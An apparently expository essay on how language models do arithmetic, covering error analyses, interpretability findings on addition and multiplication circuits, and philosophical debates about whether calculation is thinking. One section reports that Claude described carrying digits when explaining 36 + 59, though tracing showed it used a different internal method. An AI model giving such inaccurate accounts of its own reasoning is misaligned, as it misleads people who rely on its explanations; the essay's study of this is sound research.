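Another test is to swap the numbers. A model that makes random errors will sometimes get A + B right and B + A wrong, but it shouldn't do so every time. Yan and colleagues tested 50,000 pairs of numbers ten times in each order, with some randomness in the choice of each token. Llama 3.1 8B got 3,232 of the pairs right in one order and wrong in the other on at least half of the tries, but only 6 on all ten, which looks like random error. Llama 3.3 70B did so on all ten tries for 1,771 pairs. Random errors could hardly produce that many, so the larger model's method must have depended on which number came first.

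### How random sums can flatter a model

A model can also do well on random sums with a wrong method, because these sums rarely contain long chains of carries. For example, an adder could write its answer from left to right and look only three columns ahead to see whether a carry is coming. If the digits in each of those columns add up to 9, it can't tell, and it assumes there is no carry.

The adder goes wrong only if some column produces a carry and the next three columns each add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, and three columns in a row each add up to 9 one time in a thousand. A twenty-digit sum has 17 places where such a run could start and still affect a later digit, so the adder fails on about 17 × 0.45 × 0.001, or 0.8%, of sums. Given 100 random twenty-digit sums, it would get all of them right nearly half the time.

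When asked to add 1 to a row of twenty nines, it gets the last four digits right because the digits it checks include the units, where the carry starts. Further left, it checks only nines and defaults to no carry. It therefore always answers with sixteen nines followed by four zeros, when the right answer is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. If it defaulted to a carry instead, it would get this sum right but fail when asked to add 0 to the same number.

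Some real models have added in roughly this way, but looking even fewer digits ahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), an earlier paper by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, reports that all the language models they studied relied on looking one digit ahead. To find the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model looks at the tens, where 4 and 5 make 9, which leads to a carry only if the units produce one. It doesn't look at the units, where 7 and 5 produce the carry that makes the answer 402. On random three-digit sums, a model that always assumed no carry in such cases would still be right about 91% of the time.

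This also makes the errors that Bie and colleagues found more ambiguous. A model that uses the right method but makes slips might make most of its mistakes on borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 and a carry from the right brings the total to 10. So would a model that doesn't take enough columns to the right into account, because it would miss some of those carries. Random sums can't easily separate these explanations. A better test would use sums with carries that travel one, two, three or more columns and check whether accuracy drops suddenly at some distance.

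### Knowing how to do it and getting it right

Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers without paper, because most people would lose track, but we don't conclude that they can't multiply. Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone knows how to do, and performance, what they manage to do under particular conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that we need the same distinction when we compare machines with people.

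This explanation could excuse any failure, so we need a way to tell when it applies. With a person, we can provide a pencil and see whether they do better. Kreitner and colleagues in effect did this with GPT-5 by letting it write out steps, and its accuracy on products rose from 14.2% to 97.8%. GPT-5 wrote the steps itself, so they didn't contain any information about multiplication that it lacked before.

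Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that 47 became 4*x* + 7 and each digit had a label showing its place. Flash then multiplied better than the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels don't teach a model how to multiply, so it seems that Flash had been making many of its mistakes because it lost track of which digit was which.

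Some failures persist even when a model has enough room to write out its work. In Kreitner and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged almost 12,000 tokens per product and still got more than half of the products wrong. Errors may have built up over so many tokens, or the model may have used a poor method, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The difference between competence and performance also helps explain how a language model can solve open problems in mathematics and still get a simple multiplication wrong. Bie and colleagues mention that models have won medals in international competitions and that mathematicians are using them to solve open problems. They cite GPT-5.2, the same model that got 127 × 82 wrong. In 2025 it solved a problem that researchers had posed at a conference three years earlier, about the running time of an algorithm related to Google's PageRank. Models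 have proved more new theorems in 2026.

This would be very strange in a person, because people learn to multiply long before they learn to prove theorems. But Sato had GPT-5.2 answer at once, while a model working on a proof can write pages of reasoning and go back over it. Many mathematicians would also make mistakes if they had to answer 127 × 82 immediately. So the wrong product doesn't cast doubt on the proof, and the proof isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 multiplies reliably when it has to answer at once.

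Sceptics have a good answer to the comparison with people. A person fails at a long sum because she gets tired or forgets a digit. A language model doesn't get tired, and all the digits stay in its input. It can also perfectly state the rule for carrying, so if it really has the rule, it should be able to apply it. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) similarly say that people easily learn the rules of addition and apply them to numbers of any length, whereas language models struggle to do so and may rely on similar cases from their training.

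Yan and colleagues gave models the rule for addition and some examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B did about 29 percentage points worse, on average, than without them. A reminder of the rule shouldn't make someone who can already add less accurate. Asking models to explain the method before adding barely changed their accuracy. These were small models from 2024, and the longer prompt itself may have lowered their accuracy, but the result suggests that they weren't using the rule they could state.

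The sceptics are right that stating a rule is different from being able to use it. Explanations of how to carry are common on the internet, so a model could repeat one from memory without using it to add. Plenty of children can also add but would struggle to explain how. A perfect explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model knows how to add, and a model that explains the rule and then breaks it isn't necessarily worse at adding than one that can't explain it.

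Noise can also affect a system that has the rule. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation is that a model has access to all the digits but doesn't attend to exactly the right ones, and that this gets worse as the number of digits grows. That would be a limit on performance, much like a person's poor memory, although the cause is different. The explanation fits the models that improve when they can write steps or label the digits, but it fits less well with Llama 3.3 70B, which kept giving different answers when the same two numbers changed places.

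## How trained models arrive at their sums

A model's answers often fit more than one method of adding. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also look for the method inside the network.

### Reading and altering a network

As a network runs, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most of this computation happens in attention heads and neurons. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Neurons, the small units in each layer, respond to patterns in the information that has arrived there.

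A probe can show that a network's activations contain the last digit of a sum, as Baeumel and colleagues found in their networks, but the network may not use that information. Researchers find out what it uses by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to test which parts of a model matter to a calculation. They gave the model one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one part's activations with those it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If 158 becomes less likely as the answer and 38 more likely, that part matters to the calculation. A cruder test is to knock out a part by setting its output to zero or to its average over many problems. Any damage to a network may lower its accuracy, so researchers compare the result with the effect of knocking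 out other parts, or test problems where the part shouldn't matter.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations. The two numbers and the answer each had to fit in one token, which limited Llama 3 8B to numbers up to 1,000.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads brought information about the numbers and the operation to the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network's layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

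Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of rule.

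Crude rules can together single out an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers from 130 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three.

When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it didn't. Disabling neurons whose rules matched a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of unrelated ones. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true even early in training, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

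Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Their case against memorised answers is strong, because about 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, and 3,200 neurons can't include one for each pair. Their case against an algorithm is weaker, because an algorithm could also run on neurons that each respond to a range or a last digit. The researchers chose the types of rule, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the network.

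The rules also help explain the models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, plenty of neurons still matched the problem, but they supported the right answer slightly less than on problems it got right. A model that works like this could easily be better with some numbers than with others, as Razeghi and colleagues found when they compared GPT-J's multiplication by 24 and by 23.

### Numbers as positions on dials

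In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They found a method that looks much more like an algorithm. The models added numbers from 0 to 99 and got between 77% and 98% of the sums right.

In these models, part of the representation of a number grows steadily with the number, like a position on a ruler. The rest repeats at regular intervals, like the hand of a dial. On a dial with ten marks, 6, 16 and 36 all point the same way. The models have dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. A ruler combined with a dial gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. In mathematical terms, the number *a* is represented by a mixture of nine quantities: *a* itself, and

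cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To add two numbers, you add their angles. The marks on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, so 36 lands on the 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 lands on the 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. The mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of the answer, 95. The same steps on the hundred-mark dial give 95 itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks.

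"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses patching to test the idea that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. In effect, the experiment gave GPT-J a sum like 12 + 59, replaced its activations for 12 with those the helix formula predicts for 36, and measured how much the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rose. At the best layer, the score rose 86% as much as it did with GPT-J's real activations for 36. With a formula that had the same number of terms but no periodic ones, the figure was only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

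In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into a numeral. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't work out how the neurons get from two helices to the third. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

but they couldn't find this calculation in the network. So their explanation covers what goes into the addition and what comes out, but the adding itself is still missing.

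The dials and the narrow rules may be two descriptions of many of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a rule, and it also responds to one position on the ten-mark dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the most important neurons' inputs with values from a formula based on the dials, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values, so some rules may not fit the dials. The helix also captured less of what GPT-J used when it divided by 5 or multiplied by 1.5.

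### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested their conclusions by altering the original model.

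For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

- Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92.
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. This method needs no separate carrying step, because the rough total already includes the 10 from 6 + 9.

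If the rough total were too far off, the model would answer 85 or 105, an error of exactly ten. Many of the errors that Sato found in the Qwen2.5 models' products were also multiples of ten. Those errors might come from a similar method, though Claude's sums don't show how Qwen2.5 multiplies.

Dials would suit this method well. The marks on a hundred-mark dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly noisy network could get only a rough total from it. The marks on a ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

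The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside ordinary sums. In one text, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. So Claude can use the same piece of arithmetic wherever predicting the text requires it, even without a plus sign.

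The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Claude might therefore also use a stored answer to 36 + 59 that the method missed. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that Claude worked out the answer in two steps but also used a direct shortcut.

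### How Claude said it had added them

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but to do them by a different method, which developed as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right.

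This is good evidence that we can't find out how a model adds by asking it. Claude's explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that Claude used a different method.

Claude might still carry when it writes out the columns, and models may have some access to their own workings. In the later experiments that Kim cites, a more capable model could sometimes report a concept that a researcher had added to its activations.

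People have similar gaps. Someone who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1 can usually tell you so, but hardly anyone can say how they recalled that 6 + 9 is 15. Most people would say they just knew it, whereas Claude described steps that it doesn't seem to have taken.

### How a small network learned to multiply

Knowing the rough size and last digit of a long product is not enough to determine its middle digits. Bai and colleagues looked inside their two small networks to see why ordinary training had failed on four-digit products, while training on examples with the written working gradually removed had succeeded.

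The unsuccessful network still got about 81% of individual digits right. Once it had learned the outer digits, only its errors on the middle ones could drive further learning, but it stopped improving. Bai and colleagues think it was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the errors. To get a middle digit right, the network has to combine several pairs of digits from different places, and learning to use just one pair probably helps very little.

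Researchers tested a successful and an unsuccessful network by changing one digit of a problem at a time and measuring the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the digits they depend on, while some of these links were missing in the unsuccessful one. Probes also recovered the column totals, including carries, much more accurately from the successful network.

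Bai and colleagues then traced how the successful network brings the right digits together. Call the digits of the two factors *a*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub>, with the units on the right. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on three products, *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>, and on the carry from the tens. The network reads and writes every number units first. As it goes along, each attention head in its first layer takes in one digit from each factor and stores the result at the current token:

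| Token where the network stores the result | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|
| *b*<sub>0</sub> | *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub> |
| *b*<sub>2</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub>; *a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> |
| Units digit of the answer | *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub>; *a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> |

When the network is about to output the hundreds digit, attention heads in its second layer collect the information stored at these tokens. Lines drawn from the hundreds digit to the tokens, and from each token to its pairs of digits, form a tree. Each of the answer's other digits has a similar tree.

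An attention head only blends the representations of its two digits, although Bai and colleagues say that the network stores partial products. The blend identifies the pair, but something else in the network, presumably the neurons, still has to turn 7 and 6 into 42. The representations of the digits form a pattern much like the dials in GPT-J. The five even digits form one pentagon and the five odd digits form another, and together the pentagons make a prism.

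The evidence for the tree comes from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. This is less direct than patching, because a head can take in information that the network doesn't need. But the network that was also trained to predict each column's total formed a similar tree and got 99% of the products right, which further supports the idea that the unsuccessful network failed because it lacked the right links.

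### A place for the carry

A much simpler change, putting a space between the digits, can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply numbers with up to four digits, again without written steps. With spaces, the networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products right in three training runs. Without spaces, a network got 1% right in the one run they tried.

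The researchers suggest that the spaces help because each one gives the network an extra token in which to prepare the next digit. Without a space, the activations at one token have to both represent the current digit and predict the next. The extra tokens might also help simply by allowing more computation, and the researchers plan to test this.

The researchers found that the activations at the space before each digit of the answer formed a ring. The position on the ring matched the carry into that digit's column, which ranged from 0 to 30. To test whether the network used this position, they paired problems in which the products in a column had the same or nearly the same total, but the carry was 5 in one problem and 10 in the other. They then copied the activations at the space before that column's digit, and nowhere else, from the first problem into the second. Copying them after the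 fifth layer made the network write the digit that a carry of 5 would give in 84% of cases.

This result was for the fourth digit from the right. For some other digits, the carry first appeared at a neighbouring space and moved to the correct one later. Satariyan and colleagues point out that the activations might hold the column's total with the carry already added, which their test can't distinguish from the carry alone. Either way, the network works out an intermediate result that depends on the columns to the right, much as a person does on paper. Nearly all its remaining mistakes were digits that were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

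### What networks learn first

The networks in *Shattered Compositionality* learned to add four numbers of up to three digits by starting with the highest place value, even when they had to write the units first. A child learning column addition starts with the units.

The paper explains this by how far each digit narrows down the answer. If one of the numbers starts with a 9, the total is likely to be large. But a single units digit can't be used to predict the last digit of the total unless you know what the column carried, because the other units digits could be anything. For example, if two units digits add up to less than 10 and one of them is a 7, the last digit of the answer can only be 7, 8 or 9. So a network that has learned something about the higher digits can use it to learn the lower ones.

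To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every answer in the training data with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. In another test, they left the answers correct but didn't train the network to predict the thousands digit, and again it did no better than chance on the other digits. The order of learning stayed much the same in networks of up to 100 million weights and in Pythia-1B, a language model they trained further on these sums. The researchers studied only the networks' answers, so they can't say which parts of the networks produced them.

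Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, got a different result with one-layer transformers that added two five-digit numbers. The transformers learned the units digit fastest. They learned to add digits first, then to use a carry, and finally to pass a carry through a further column. The two studies differed in the number of layers and addends, so there may be no single order in which transformers learn to add.

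Qiu and colleagues also found that the three attention heads in one network had clearly different roles. The network multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit and wrote the answer starting with the units digit. Disabling one head raised the network's average error score from 0 to 5.6 on digits that needed no carry, while disabling either of the others raised it to less than 0.7. Of those two, one mattered most for using carries and the other for passing them on.

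The same design got no products of two five-digit numbers right. It got 99.9% right when it had more layers and wrote its answers starting with the units digit, and writing out the steps helped almost as much. Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers and people may use some of the same processes for arithmetic. The evidence for this is weak, because almost anything that learns will learn easy parts before hard ones and do better when a problem is broken into smaller steps.

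### Between a table and a procedure

None of the methods that researchers have traced is a plain table of answers or the full schoolbook procedure:

| Study | What the network stores or represents | How it gets the answer | Numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Thousands of narrow rules | Adds up the rules' support for each answer | Up to 1,000 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Each number's position on a ruler and four dials | Combines the positions, by steps still unknown | 0 to 99 |
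| Lindsey and colleagues | Sums of last digits and of rough sizes | Finds the total that fits both | Mostly two digits |
| Bai and colleagues | Pairs of digits | Collects the pairs for each column through a tree | Four digits |
| Satariyan and colleagues | A carry for each column | Uses the carry to work out the next digit | Up to four digits |

Claude seems to add two-digit numbers by combining an estimate with a ten-by-ten table for the last digit, like the one in Levesque's Book B. Surprisingly, it doesn't rely on a table of two-digit sums, though one would easily fit. Combining the estimate and the last-digit table counts as computing by the definitions used here, although the pieces are memorised.

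A method can be a way of computing and still work only for short numbers. The estimate in Claude's method must be within five of the correct total. For 36 + 59 that allows an error of about 5%, but for two forty-digit numbers it would allow an error of only about one part in 10<sup>39</sup>. An estimate that precise would already give almost all the digits of the answer. The dials have a similar problem, because a dial with more marks is harder to read. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model that reads each digit separately would also need a way to combine them. Bai and colleagues' tree links digits at fixed places in a four-digit problem, so there is no reason to expect it to work for five digits. These limits may partly explain why transformers are so bad at length generalisation.

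To add long numbers, a model could use one of these methods on each group of digits and pass carries between the groups, much as Levesque's Book C treats a whole block of digits as one. That would be a real procedure, but with more memorised pieces than people use. Models that get twenty-digit sums right probably do something like this, but in these studies, researchers traced large language models only on numbers that fit in one or two tokens. Researchers have traced carries most closely in far smaller networks that learned only arithmetic.

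When a model writes out its working, each column becomes a short sum that these methods can handle, and the model can read the carry from its own text. Anyone can then check that part of the procedure. But researchers would still have to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes, because Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 also looked like working but didn't match how it got the answer.

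## Whether correct calculation amounts to understanding

Suppose a language model adds numbers of any length by a real procedure, passing carries from one column to the next. Searle wouldn't have been impressed, because he had already granted that his adding machine calculates. But he never argued for his claim that the machine has no thoughts at all, and the philosopher Larry Hauser thought the claim was much harder to defend than it looks. Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993), called his calculator Cal and offered this argument:

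1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Hauser found it ironic that philosophers once denied that animals have minds because animals can't do things like mathematics, while their successors deny that machines have minds because machines lack the feelings and senses that animals have.

The argument is valid unless "calculate" or "think" changes meaning partway through. So Hauser's opponents have to name something that is present when a person calculates and missing when Cal does. Hauser considered consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity as candidates.

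### What Cal might lack

Presumably you experience something when you work out that 2 + 9 is 11, and Hauser's pocket calculator, Cal, experiences nothing. Hauser replied that if we had to detect consciousness before saying that something calculates, none of us could say it of anyone else. He insisted that we apply the same standard to people and machines. That is fair, but other people have brains like ours and Cal doesn't, so someone could apply one standard to both and still reach different verdicts. Comparing brains doesn't help with a language model that can talk about its sums, because it resembles us in some ways and not in others.

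People also object that computers lack autonomy and only do what we tell them. Hauser asked how we know that we are any different. If we know it because we feel free, this is the objection from consciousness again, and he couldn't see how else we could know it. The philosopher William Rapaport added that calculators do things nobody told them to do. On many calculators, you can raise a number to a power by pressing "×" and then "=" several times, though the manual doesn't mention it. The objection is even weaker against a language model, because nobody programmed its way of adding.

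The objection from unity is that Cal can do nothing except calculate, and perhaps an ability counts as thinking only in something that has other mental abilities. Hauser imagined a laptop, Sparky, that adds by exactly the same steps as Cal but can also do other things. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because of those other abilities. Hauser asked how many other abilities a machine would need, which ones, and why.

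### Weak and strong senses of thinking

Rapaport commented on Hauser's argument at a 1991 conference in Chicago, and *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains the whole exchange. Rapaport distinguished two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, it means having at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in this sense, which Rapaport found unsurprising and compared to saying that thermostats have beliefs. In the maximal sense, thinking means having all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test. Calculating isn't thinking in that sense, so the argument fails.

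Rapaport also said that Cal doesn't know what adding is, or what the numeral "1" has to do with the number 1. To do more than calculate, it would need a full theory of arithmetic, and it would have to set its own problems and interpret its own answers. Sparky's other abilities don't help, because its word processor isn't connected to its calculating program.

A language model comes much closer to meeting Rapaport's standard than Cal does. It can make up a sum, say what it might be for and use the answer in a shopping list. Its arithmetic is also connected to its other abilities. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used the same feature to add 6 + 9 in a sum and to predict the year of a journal's volume. By Rapaport's standard, this kind of connection is far better evidence of thinking than calculating correctly with numbers fifty digits longer would be.

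Rapaport wondered how little a machine could do and still think. He imagined a MiniCal, which can add only 2 and 3, and a MicroCal, which is a card with the question 2 + 3 on the front and the answer on the back. He credited the idea for the MicroCal to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He was inclined to draw the line between devices that run programs and things like books of tables. That line differs from the one between computing and retrieving. Levesque's Book A is only a book, but a machine that retrieved every answer from it would still be running a program.

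Hauser didn't accept that "thinking" has two senses. He argued that Lake Michigan contains much more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. If thinking in the full sense meant passing the Turing test, his cat Mary Jane wouldn't think either, although she knows where her food bowl is. He quoted Searle, who had written in another context that we shouldn't multiply meanings beyond necessity.

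Hauser seems to be right that if thinking comes in degrees, we don't need two meanings for the word "thinking". But this does little to show that Cal understands anything. A thing could have one mental ability and still have no idea what a number is, unless that ability already involves thinking about numbers. Hauser believed it does, so his case depends on his answer to the objection from intentionality.

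### Do machines add, or do people add with them?

In 1980 Searle would have rejected Hauser's first premise. Fred Dretske rejected the second, arguing in a 1985 address, *Machines and the Mental*, and again in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), that computers don't even do arithmetic. He distinguished what people do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. When you add up a bill on a calculator, you do the adding. The calculator only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. For Dretske, symbols carry information for a machine only if they matter to the machine.

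One of Rapaport's examples challenges this view. A person who never learned to add has instructions for using a calculator. She adds by pressing the buttons, but she can truthfully say she doesn't know how to add. If the calculator isn't adding either, it is hard to say where the skill comes from. Dretske could attribute it to the calculator's designers, but nobody designed a language model's method of adding.

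According to Hauser, Dretske thought that computers lack the right causal connections between signs and things. On this view, your word "dog" means dogs because the sight or sound of a dog can prompt you to use it. Hauser preferred this to Searle's version of the objection because other people can check whether such connections exist. He still thought the requirement was too strict. Somebody blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, wrote books, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in them meant nothing to her.

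Numerals fit the theory even less well, because nobody can see or hear the number two, and it can't cause anything. Dretske could reasonably ask, at most, that anyone who uses numerals be able to count with them. Hauser pointed out that counting requires very little contact with the world. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the number of times she carried in a mental sum. He thought Cal could meet the same condition by counting key presses and repeated steps in its own program.

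Rapaport replied that Cal is only a pocket calculator and can't count its key presses. But he thought it still connects numerals with numbers, because its buttons and display are linked to internal structures that serve as the numbers. He admitted that someone might call those structures numerals too, but didn't pursue the point. Searle would have pursued it, since he objected that all a computer has is more symbols.

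Even if Cal could count key presses, that hardly seems enough to give its numerals meaning. A turnstile counts the people who go through it, but few would say the figures on its dial mean anything to the turnstile.

### Plus and quus

Hauser and Dretske both assumed that a person who adds is definitely adding. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned even this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains his example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

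*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the sums you have ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus rather than quus. He agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he doesn't doubt your memory. But you never told yourself in advance how to answer 68 + 57. Kripke writes, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

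A tester has the same problem with a language model. If the model gets every sum right up to 100 digits, its answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that matches addition up to 100 digits and gives 5 for anything longer. Testing up to 200 digits rules out that function but not one that changes at 201, and however long the tests are, infinitely many functions fit the results. This problem doesn't affect the argument that long sums can't come from a table of stored answers, because a machine that worked out quus would also be computing its answers.

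In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They conclude that a high score on any fixed set of problems, even unusual ones, doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule. They also think the argument explains why we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite examples.

The first conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow. People also learn to add from a finite number of examples, so the quus puzzle applies equally to them. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer for you to give to 68 + 57, not whether you will give it. We can only find out by experiment whether a model will fail on longer numbers.

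A natural reply to the sceptic is that plus is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis thought adding was a more natural thing to intend than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction", because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports several objections, including that you know what you mean by "plus" without asking which theory about your past behaviour is the simplest. This is a serious problem for Lewis, but not for someone studying a language model from outside, who has to compare theories anyway. Simplicity is a sensible guide there, but it can mislead, since the collections of narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found were not an obvious first guess.

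### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine how a model gets its answers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes Llama 3 8B as representing the structure of the sum first, then the carries and column totals, then the digits of the result, and finally the output. If researchers could show that a network passes carries between columns, and that nothing in it checks whether a number has reached 57, they could reject the quus hypothesis in its original form.

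In a 1984 lecture that Burgess describes in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add but can't multiply in every case. Burgess illustrates the difficulty with an invented function, "nultiplication", which gives the same answers as multiplication for numbers below some limit *N* and 0 for anything larger. Because *N* is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever do anything that shows whether it is multiplying or nultiplying.

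Kripke argued that a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that physical facts don't determine what it is supposed to do. So we can't establish that a machine is multiplying by saying that it would always give the product if it never ran out of memory or broke down. If it gives 0 for two enormous numbers, it has malfunctioned as a multiplier but not as a nultiplier, which is supposed to give 0 for those numbers. With a calculator, we can appeal to the designers' intentions to decide which it is. We couldn't do that with an identical object that fell from the sky, and Kripke thought we can't do it with a brain either.

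A language model falls between the calculator and the brain, because people designed it but did not design its way of adding. As a predictor of text, it is working properly when it continues a story with a child's wrong answer. If developers later reward it for accuracy and somebody asks it the same sum, that answer is a mistake. So even with a perfect description of the weights, we couldn't tell whether a dropped carry is a malfunction without also saying which job we are judging the model by.

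Some philosophers try to answer Kripke by appealing to dispositions, meaning what a person would say if asked. Before anybody asked you for 68 + 57, you were already disposed to answer 125, so perhaps that disposition made it true that you meant plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kripke objected that our dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that we would die before we finished reading them. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break if struck near a distant star, even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be unchanged there, while you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that you have the potential to be world champion.

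*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual explanation of how a physical object can compute a function survives Kripke's criticisms and isn't circular. Even if that is right about machines, explaining what people mean by their dispositions has a further problem, because people are sometimes disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone always says that 6 + 5 is 10, that 6 + 6 is 11 and that 6 + 7 is 12. If she means whatever function fits her answers, she is working out some other function correctly. We would normally say that she is trying to add and making mistakes. Kripke thought this was the main trouble with dispositions, since they determine what she will say but not what she ought to say given what she means by "plus".

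Llama 3.3 70B raises the same question, because it consistently got some sums right with the numbers in one order and wrong with them in the other. We call the wrong answers errors because we assume the model is adding.

Searle can't use the argument of Kripke's sceptic against machines, because the sceptic also rejects the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a special conscious experience. Whatever it feels like to mean addition, the feeling doesn't determine the answer to 68 + 57. If the sceptic is right, Searle's own addition of 2 + 2 is no more intrinsically addition than a calculator's.

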